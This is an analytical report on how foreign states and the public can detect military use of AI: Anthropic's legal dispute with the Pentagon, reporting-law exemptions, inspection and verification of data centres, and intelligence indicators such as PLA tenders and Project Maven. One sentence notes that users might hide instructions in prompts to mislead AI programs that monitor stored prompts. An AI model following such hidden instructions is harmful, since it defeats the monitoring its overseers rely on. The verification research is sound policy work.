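According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of the resulting lawsuits, the company has no continuing access to Claude or its monitoring systems once the military deploys the model through a partner's platform. Anthropic has no "direct visibility into how the model is being used" and cannot enforce its usage policy there, and its staff cannot log in to change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon may give cleared Anthropic engineers access, but only for its own purposes and under its supervision.

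Anthropic had a strong motive to make this argument, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, partly on the theory that it could interfere with Claude during military operations. But by August 2026, in a parallel case in California, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic lacked a back door into the deployed model. Anthropic's account of what it cannot see is therefore fairly reliable, at least for classified systems of this kind.

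The California court set aside one of the Pentagon's designations that month. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority objected to restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude before delivery. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now take similar action against any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

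Suppliers may respond by asking fewer questions about military use, which would leave them with less to disclose. The ruling may not be final, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Journalists, insiders and officials revealed most of what outsiders learned about military use of Microsoft's and Anthropic's systems. The main public disclosures did not come from either company's automatic monitoring. Lawsuits then forced both sides in the Anthropic dispute to put technical details on the record.

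### Which government gets the records

A cloud provider's private records usually go only to a government with legal power over the provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require American companies to hand over data the companies control, even if it is stored abroad. A foreign military that rents computing from an American provider therefore risks exposing its spending, and perhaps its files, to the American government.

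Israeli officials saw a similar danger in storing intelligence overseas, but Unit 8200 went ahead with it. According to documents that +972 Magazine describes, the Justice and Finance Ministries worried that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to surrender data. In 2022 the Justice Ministry also warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

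The benefit to a rival is less certain. The US government could learn a great deal from records of a Chinese company renting American chips, but the Chinese government would not normally see Amazon's records of work for the Pentagon. A rival might obtain such records through spying, a leak or a friendly government in the country where the servers are, but it could not count on any of these, and its intelligence agencies would be unlikely to announce a success.

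A provider may also help its government hide the work. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and protect its secrets, so even a privately owned Chinese cloud company could have to conceal a military customer. The government would have more control over a provider it owned. American contractors also protect classified work, and they can sue for government contracts without publishing details of their work. In either country, a domestic provider may know a lot about a military programme but be unable to tell a foreign analyst about it.

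Foreign analysts will probably learn most from records of militaries that rent computing power abroad. These militaries place information under another country's laws and depend on a company that may have reasons to cooperate with investigators. A state with enough suitable chips at home can avoid that exposure.

### Reporting laws and military exemptions

Governments could require operators to report some of this information regularly, but present laws mostly leave military work out.

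| Rule | Status | How it treats military work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres began reporting in 2024 | Exempts data centres used for defence or civil protection |
| US cloud customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024, but still not final two years later | Would cover foreign customers, not the US military |
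| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and permits national security redactions |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Cover services offered to the public, not models for an organisation's own use |

An exemption can reveal military work if developers have to claim it. The EU AI Act doesn't require developers of purely military systems to register them as exempt, so regulators don't receive a list of these systems that they could publish or lose. The Act does apply if a company offers the same system for civilian use.

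Civilian reports can still help an analyst estimate what a military might adapt. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. An army could then adapt the model for a purely military purpose, which the Act does not cover. The notice would identify a possible starting point, but not the military version or the work done on it.

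The EU's energy rule covers much smaller sites, starting at 500 kilowatts of computing power. That is enough for roughly 400 to 500 H100s and is one-twentieth of the size at which satellite detection becomes fairly reliable. Operators report their energy use, floor area and other details, but the public database gives only aggregate figures, so a foreign analyst can't use it to look up a suspicious building's electricity consumption.

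Someone with access to the individual reports could compare them with a catalogue of data centres seen in satellite images. A large data centre missing from the reports might be exempt because it serves the armed forces, or its operator might have failed to report. If 100 known sites were missing and five were military, a missing report alone would imply a one in twenty chance that a site was military. A commercial site with a few military customers would be even harder to identify, because its normal report might include their electricity in the total.

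The US Commerce Department's customer-identification proposal would require cloud providers to verify who their foreign customers are and report some who train large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. This would help Washington investigate foreign programmes that rent American compute, but it would not inform other states about American programmes. Executive Order 14110 separately required reports of very large training runs to the US government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A rival state would have needed another way to get those reports.

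California's law is the most likely of these to reveal that a company has withheld something on national security grounds. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their models. They may redact material to protect national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as the need for secrecy permits. The redacted material might concern a military customer, but it might equally contain details that would help someone make a weapon. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

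China's rules provide even fewer clues about its armed forces. Companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public have to register them, and the Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of them. Those lists help outsiders identify civilian models that the PLA could use. But China's cybersecurity and data security laws leave military networks and data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A PLA model would not normally belong on the civilian register, so not finding one there is not evidence that the PLA has none.

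## Inspecting declared data centres under an arms control agreement

Domestic reporting laws mostly leave out military AI, and the reports they require go to the operator's own government. An arms control agreement could instead allow foreign inspectors into a state's declared data centres. Treaties provide for intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

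Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute such differences to two properties of a technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while many military drones look like civilian ones.

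Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It determines how much inspectors would see that is unrelated to the agreement. They learn little about a country's tanks from visiting a nuclear plant, but in a shipyard they may learn about every kind of vessel built there.

States need inspections to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes those inspections risky to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

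### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases. The counts below come from their list.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated powers |
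| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1, with no means of verification |

Long-range rockets became easier to limit once missiles and space rockets were easier to tell apart. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space missions. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets were larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed limits.

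Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted to ban the US space shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might settle questions about such spacecraft but could also reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

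The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains only five cases. For one of them, motor vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe list no agreement that states considered. Their sorting also involves judgement. They score both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons low on military integration and high on civilian integration, but they count chemical weapons as narrow and put biological weapons in the dead zone. If chemical weapons were in the dead zone too, it would include a treaty with intrusive inspections. Wide civilian use may therefore be less of an obstacle than the table suggests. Wide military use may matter more, because only specialised units handled chemical weapons, so inspectors had little else to see.

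### Where AI compute falls

The 24 technologies do not include AI, and Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors because they are not weapons in themselves. They predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control AI, because evidence of a system's military purpose would lie deep in its software and states would refuse to reveal algorithms they also use elsewhere. They suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

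Compute has low distinguishability on their four tests. Military and civilian data centres can be identical, developers train both kinds of model in much the same way, and one building can serve both kinds of customer. Conversion is also fast, as Anthropic's takeover of the chips at xAI's Colossus 1 showed. Integration is high because the same chips can run chatbots, scientific research, intelligence analysis and targeting.

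Inspectors can judge the amount of compute more easily than its purpose. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that large training clusters fall between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that needs a lot of power and cooling, but it may do commercial and military work at the same time.

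Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. It would not limit how powerful a model either country could build. An undeclared run above that size would break the agreement whatever its purpose, so inspectors could establish a violation without proving that the work was military.

### From declaration to challenge visit

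Baker and colleagues propose that companies and agencies with thousands of AI chips declare which clusters they own and what they run on them. Declarations of what they run would cover models, data and training code, so operators would submit these through technology designed to keep the contents from inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a declaration gives inspectors a limited list of claims to check. The supply of chips is finite, so the more chips inspectors can tie to declared work, the fewer remain for undeclared work.

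Inspectors would then check that the declared chips exist and are where they should be. They would not have to look at every one. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, gives the chance that a random sample of *n* items includes at least one fault, when a share *p* of all the items is faulty:

chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

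Suppose an operator has secretly removed 1,000 chips from a site with 100,000. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed only 100 chips, which is enough to adapt an existing model, inspectors need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Baker and colleagues propose using random checks to track chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips already in use would be harder to trace.

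Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone moved chips or interfered with monitoring equipment. The IAEA already uses cameras that reveal tampering. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its plans, preferably during construction, to check that it has no hidden room for extra chips. Baker and colleagues regard both measures as supplements to stronger checks.

Compute accounting means checking that the work reported for a data centre accounts for all of its computing capacity. Sensors would record the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors would compare the readings with those expected from the declared work. Hidden work might make declared jobs seem unusually slow, or make the chips use more power than those jobs need.

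If inspectors can account for only 95% of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 5,000 could complete a training run at the 2024 frontier in about two months, or perform 10²³ FLOP, enough to adapt an existing model, in about 14 hours. Baker and colleagues think that accurate accounting might require a sensor for every chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

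Accounting works only if the declared jobs are genuine, so inspectors would also re-run samples of them. An operator might declare that it used particular code and data to train a model. Inspectors would pick random segments of the training record, repeat the calculations on secure computers and compare the results. If 300 samples all match, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, and 3,000 matching samples lower the limit to 0.1%. The number of samples needed is the same for large and small data centres.

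Small jobs could still escape detection. If the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s lied about a single 10²³ FLOP job, 3,000 samples spread evenly over a year's chip-hours would have only about a one in five chance of including any part of that job.

When inspectors rerun a calculation that an operator has reported honestly, their result may not match exactly, because chips round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya argues that inspectors could reproduce a result exactly if the operator recorded the chip type, the model's weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has reproduced results this way for a small open model. Fabricated records are a harder problem, because an operator might construct a convincing record of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues list detecting such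 fakes as an open research problem.

Checks at declared sites cannot reveal a cluster elsewhere, so an agreement would also need challenge inspections of suspect sites. Satellite images or public information might help identify these sites, but Baker and colleagues expect such sources to miss well-hidden ones. In Daley's example, a jointly run technical body would request limited access when evidence suggested a violation.

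Refusing an inspection would look suspicious but would not prove anything. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, information that foreign powers could use to attack his regime.

Technical discrepancies can also be ambiguous, since a mismatch might come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. Cankaya warns that cheats could pass off violations as errors if inspectors excuse errors too readily, but that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation. Both sides would have to test the system beforehand to learn how often innocent errors occur. Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response that starts with a request for clarification and could lead to a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

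Inspectors have to work quickly. Daley points out that if they discover a banned run after the model has been trained and copied, they can report what happened but can't give advance warning. At a site that can finish a run in a month, they would need to check the work while it was under way.

### What works with present hardware

Inspectors could start the physical checks as soon as states let them in. Assessments by Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Cankaya suggest that checks on the computing itself need more development.

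| Step | Possible with present hardware | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Lists of sites, owners and chips | A trusted way to declare models and data without revealing them |
| Chip count | Random checks of chips on site | Tracing chips already sold, and chip identities that are hard to forge |
| Cameras and design checks | Security cameras and building inspections | Protection against skilled tampering |
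| Compute accounting | Rough comparisons of power use with declared work | Suitable sensors, and better predictions of what each job should use |
| Re-running samples | Exact replay of a small model | Detection of fabricated records, and secure computers for the tests |
| Challenge visits | Visits by human inspectors | Ways to protect unrelated secrets at the site |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually become confident in the results of verification, by using six largely independent layers of checks. For now, they expect that a capable state could get round the technical checks.

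The main technical disagreement is over the chips' own security features. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing, which some leading AI chips already offer, could allow a quick start. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current versions could withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

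Cankaya proposes inspecting data centres with network taps, which copy the data passing through a data centre's cables, instead of relying on chips that both sides trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for inspecting warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The taps would use existing kinds of components. The aim is to install the system within weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, but nobody has yet built it in full.

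To monitor models in use, inspectors could tap the links in and out of a group of a few hundred chips, where prompts and answers pass. Training sends far more data between chips, so inspectors would have to treat the entire training cluster as one group or use much faster taps. Baker and colleagues think the most thorough taps would require redesigned networking hardware. Cankaya's design therefore looks closer to practical use for monitoring models in use than for monitoring training, although most proposed agreements focus on training.

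### What an honest training record leaves out

Even if inspectors confirm that the declared code and data produced the declared model, and that the chips did nothing else, they may not learn whether the military will use the model. An accurate record of Claude's training, for example, would have contained no hint that the US military would use it in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

In the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, inspectors must first establish that a declaration is accurate and then test whether the declared work obeys the rules. To limit military models, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the training data, for example by banning data about weapons. This might catch a model trained to recognise radar signals from missile batteries, but it would not catch a general-purpose model that learned from ordinary text and received its military task later. They add that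 small-scale AI, which their scheme does not cover, is often enough for a narrow military job.

Inspectors could learn more about a model's purpose by examining how people use it. Cankaya's system would let them use AI programs to search samples of stored prompts and answers for forbidden uses. States would first have to agree on what counts as military use. Even then, a request to plan a delivery route may look the same whether the lorries carry food or shells. Users might also hide instructions in their prompts to mislead the AI programs. Above all, a state could avoid these checks by copying the finished weights to a small cluster that nobody monitors.

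Harack and colleagues prefer rules on developing models to rules on using them, largely because they expect development rules to be easier to verify. An agreement that followed this preference could expose a large secret training run, but armies could still use civilian models in secret.

### Exemptions for military sites

States might demand an exemption for military data centres, like the one in the EU's energy reporting rules. A complete exemption would defeat much of the purpose of inspection, because a state could declare every civilian cluster honestly and do its hidden work at an exempt base. Chips sent to the base would no longer be counted, so inspectors could not tell whether it held 1,000 or 100,000. Even 20,000 H100s could complete a training run at the 2024 frontier in about two weeks.

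A narrower exemption could let inspectors count the chips going to military sites without examining the work done on them. Other states would then know the size of the military's declared stock. This would also make civilian inspections more useful, because a state could no longer explain missing chips by saying that the military had them.

Even a count could be hard to accept, because armed forces that depend on AI will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. The rival could use the locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres in sealed containers, which the armed forces could move to secret locations while equipment inside continued to monitor the chips. Baker and colleagues are less worried about revealing locations. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and they think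 states could protect data centres through deterrence and physical shielding.

Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. The US Army, by contrast, plans for private companies to build large data centres on military land at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. If military bases were exempt from inspection, the exemption could cover the commercial customers' chips as well as the Army's. Without an exemption, foreign inspectors would have to enter the bases.

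### Transparency and security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described a transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but the same information can expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If no level of openness is both sufficient and safe, states will prefer to keep competing.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, gives the example of an agreement that bans a weapon from military bases. A state has to reveal where its bases are so that inspectors can confirm the weapon is absent. American and Soviet teams also routinely gathered intelligence during inspections, and both governments quietly accepted it.

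States can limit the damage from inspections by restricting visits. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited when and where inspectors could go to count aircraft and armoured vehicles. That approach is less promising for AI, because inspectors have to examine the computing to tell what the chips are doing.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy disappears when a state can collect the evidence without the other side's help, because an agreement then reveals nothing new. The visibility of the civilian AI industry could therefore make arms control easier. If a rival can already estimate a data centre's size well from satellite images and chip sales, the owner loses little by letting inspectors confirm it. The details of models and workloads are much harder to observe from outside, so inspecting them carries most of the risk of exposing secrets.

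Daley argues that better monitoring could increase that risk. Even brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power data and job advertisements to work out when a new model was due. It could also store them and analyse them years later with better AI.

A state that fears inspectors will use their access for espionage will provide less data. Its rival will then be less certain that the state is complying and will ask for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the same uncertainty to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

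There is no AI inspection agreement against which to test this argument, but nuclear history supports part of it. A large underground cavity can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed states could easily exploit this and considered any remaining chance of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. The two sides disagreed partly about how much risk was tolerable, which better seismology alone could not settle.

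However, better monitoring does not always set off Daley's feedback loop. Vaynman expects agreements to become more likely when a state can observe more from outside its rival's borders, because this reduces the need for inspections. Better inspections can also help if the inspected state can control what inspectors collect and confirm that they took nothing else. Daley calls this control "filterability" and wants agreements to require it from the start.

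### Checking data without seeing it

Privacy-preserving verification is meant to answer inspectors' questions without showing them the underlying data. If it works, it weakens Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI, because that prediction assumes states would have to expose their algorithms to prove compliance.

Most designs rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. A data centre could send inspectors hashes of its records as it worked. If inspectors later questioned a record, the operator would have to produce a file that matched the hash, so it could not invent a harmless substitute.

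Harack and colleagues propose testing those files in a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together. The inspecting state would supply its own secret tests, and only the results would leave the data centre. Cankaya proposes keeping the files in the inspected state's own data centre, in an isolated room with at least three sets of computers. The inspected state, the inspecting state and a third party would each have a set they trusted. All three sets would run the same test, and a result could leave the room only if their results matched. An optical splitter on the outgoing cable would let the inspected state see exactly what the inspecting state received.

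A malicious computer could still leak information by disagreeing with the others at chosen moments, and each disagreement could convey one bit. Cankaya proposes a limit on such disagreements, but warns that even a few leaked bits could matter when the room contains model weights and customer data.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for such a room. They prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about its private inputs, but they are still slow to generate. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The chip could normally do the calculation in less than a second. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would occupy one chip for almost three days, which is practical for a small model. Frontier models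 are much larger, and current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

Some limits would remain even with better cryptography. A yes-or-no test covers only the question the two states agreed on, so inspectors may miss a military use that nobody anticipated. Cankaya proposes keeping the records and testing them again with newer software, but Daley expects states to fear the prospect of future tests. Daley adds that a proof can limit what the inspection itself reveals, but cannot stop a rival's intelligence agencies from combining the result with other sources. Governments would also still have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

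### What is in force today

No agreement now in force lets one state's inspectors into another's data centres to check AI work. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 includes no verification.

States could begin joint tests of verification methods without waiting for a treaty. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI verification needs much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, to measure what each method can detect and what information it leaks.

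The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is much weaker than an inspection agreement. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Tests of a company's models could reveal dangerous abilities but would not show how many chips a state had or what its army was doing with them.

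The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The two countries together have received most of the AI compute added since 2022.

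## Staff, publications and purchasing as intelligence indicators

Without inspectors inside a rival's data centres, foreign analysts have to use information about staff and written records to work out what the computing is for. A military AI programme needs researchers, most of whom previously worked elsewhere, and equipment that someone has to order.

Civilian AI researchers normally publish papers, speak at conferences abroad and announce new jobs online, which gives analysts a baseline. If several specialists in one subject stop publishing within a year, move to an institute that doesn't describe its work and no longer travel, an analyst has a reason to look more closely. For frontier research, the number of people to watch is manageable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives a very rough estimate of tens of thousands worldwide. But ordinary software engineers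 can adapt a civilian model for a military task, and there are millions of them.

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities may have been protecting military work, but worries about commercial secrets or arrests abroad would explain the advice just as well.

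Orders for cooling units, transformers and generators that match no known building project could also point to a hidden site, months before the equipment arrives. This method is too imprecise to detect small programmes, though. A site with 20,000 H100s needs about 26 MW. In a country that installs, say, 5,000 MW of data centre equipment a year, that is about 0.5% of the total, and ordinary companies often order equipment before they announce what it is for. Smuggled chips may not appear in the order books.

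### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known case of inferring secret research from a halt in publication dates from the Second World War. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940, was in the armed forces by 1942. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb.

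Flyorov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

In a second version of the story, the clue was that nobody in the United States had responded to the discovery of spontaneous fission. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin recalled that this helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The American physicist Herbert York recorded his account, which JF Ptak Science Books quotes. The two versions are compatible, since Flyorov could have looked for replies to his own paper and found that the whole subject was missing.

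Scientists did withhold nuclear research from publication, but they began before there was a large bomb programme to hide. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard campaigned to stop colleagues publishing on nuclear chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie ignored him, but the Nuclear Secrecy Blog credits Szilard with getting real checks on publication at journals in the United States, Britain and Denmark. The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to Physical Review after their discovery in December 1940, but withheld the details until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021). A Soviet reader who inferred a large American weapons project from the first gaps in 1940 would have been premature, because scientists were withholding papers out of fear that a bomb was possible.

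Flyorov could also infer only that the work existed and what it was for. The missing articles did not reveal the programme's size, location or progress, much of which the Soviet Union learned from spies. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 to intelligence reports as well as pressure from Soviet scientists. Flyorov's clue was most useful as a reason to take those reports seriously.

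### Silence when companies keep secrets too

In 1942 there were few innocent reasons for physicists to stop publishing on a whole branch of their field. AI companies have an obvious innocent reason to withhold research, which is to avoid helping their competitors. OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

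Commercial secrecy makes a halt in publishing much weaker evidence of secret military work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of research groups have secretly turned to military work, and that 80% of those stop publishing. If only 2% of the other groups have stopped, a group that has stopped publishing has about a 29% chance of doing secret military work. If half of the other groups have stopped for commercial reasons, the chance is 1.6%, little more than the 1% for a group picked at random.

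Flyorov's method of looking for missing publications still has some use where companies have less to protect. Academics need publications for their careers, and there is little commercial reason to hide research on recognising warships by radar. Companies that withhold their methods usually still release a product eventually, so commercial secrecy is a less convincing explanation when a large, well-funded team publishes and sells nothing for years.

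Filings by Chinese military researchers currently provide a baseline for this kind of comparison. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The review found 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips, filed by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. If such filings stopped while the institutions kept hiring, their absence would resemble Flyorov's clue more closely than any omission from an OpenAI technical report does.

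### What Chinese military tenders have shown

The PLA also advertises for much of the AI it wants. It launched a procurement website in 2005 to promote "integrity, fairness and openness" (Lewis, 2005, *PLA Procurement Website*). Lewis saw the site as a small step in a long effort to get soldiers the equipment they needed from a corrupt defence sector. Corruption remains a concern, and secret purchasing would make oversight harder. In August 2026 the PLA used its procurement website to ask suppliers and soldiers for tips about violations in the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles (Bloomberg, *China renews scrutiny of military procurement with call for tips*).

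The PLA also advertises because it needs to tell civilian AI suppliers what to build. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some described surprisingly sensitive goals, including finding American ships and submarines, generating deepfakes and controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was so specific because it wanted bids from commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

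CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* found 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the same two years. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which had won at least two contracts.

More recent tenders name particular civilian products. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Private firms had won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated DeepSeek use and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. In March 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack".

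The tenders are much better evidence of purpose than of scale. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. On the assumptions used earlier, they would take about six months to perform 10²³ FLOP, enough to adapt an existing model. The tender shows what one laboratory wanted, but not how many such laboratories the PLA has. The Emerging Technology Observatory has found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware, but says it cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from these documents.

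A request also doesn't establish that anyone delivered a working system. Many of the tenders in Probasco and colleagues' sample had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Reuters couldn't confirm that all the products in its review existed, or determine whether the PLA's Nvidia chips predated American export controls. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says only that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

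The greatest weakness of procurement notices for finding covert programmes is that the PLA chooses which ones to publish. Probasco and colleagues' sample contains no classified documents and no requests for major weapons systems. A secret programme could buy from firms already cleared for classified work, such as 100 Trust, a private supplier of Huawei-based computers that has won some of the largest PLA contracts in Jamestown's review. It could also order "servers" without mentioning AI. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so researchers depend on keyword searches, which would miss such a vague description.

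Researchers can also lose access to sources. Probasco and colleagues report that the documents they studied are no longer online. Governments may have copies and better sources. A joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a public annex on the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, and a classified one.

### Google and Project Maven

Chinese tenders typically show what the military wants before anyone has built it, whereas Google's employees in the United States exposed military work already under way.

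The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, and described it publicly that summer. Google joined in September under a contract through another company, ECS Federal. News of Google's role spread on an internal mailing list, and the news site Gizmodo reported it on 6 March 2018. More than 3,000 Google employees had signed a protest letter by early April. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

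Outsiders therefore learned of Google's role after about six months, compared with three and a half years for Microsoft's work with Unit 8200. One likely reason is that many more people at Google could find out about the project, and enough of them objected. But the Pentagon had never hidden Maven itself, so the employees revealed only a supplier and some details of the work. If Google's staff had supported the contract, or if only a small cleared team had known about it, the public might have learned of it much later. The exposure gave other suppliers a reason to limit who knew about their military work.

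### Eight mechanisms for finding covert projects

Google's employees had no official channel for reporting military AI work to other countries. Scher considers what such channels might look like under an international agreement to halt frontier AI research. The June 2026 study lists 28 mechanisms, eight of which are aimed at covert projects:

- **Whistleblowing.** Staff could report secret projects anonymously, with the possibility of rewards and asylum for themselves and their families. The US financial regulator's programme, which Scher takes as a model, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.
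- **Intelligence on known targets.** Agencies would monitor organisations and people with the relevant skills, including their hiring and chip rentals.
- **Searches for unknown targets.** Agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and published research to find people or groups they had not suspected.
- **Interviews.** Inspectors would question researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to question staff at chemical plants.
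- **International search warrants.** Investigators would look for notes, files and code. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows short-notice inspections of any facility, but no state has ever used that right.
- **Statements by leaders.** Heads of government would declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders.
- **Lie detection.** Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a result could at most prompt further investigation.
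- **Sting operations.** Investigators would pose as recruiters for a covert project or as customers looking for illegal compute.

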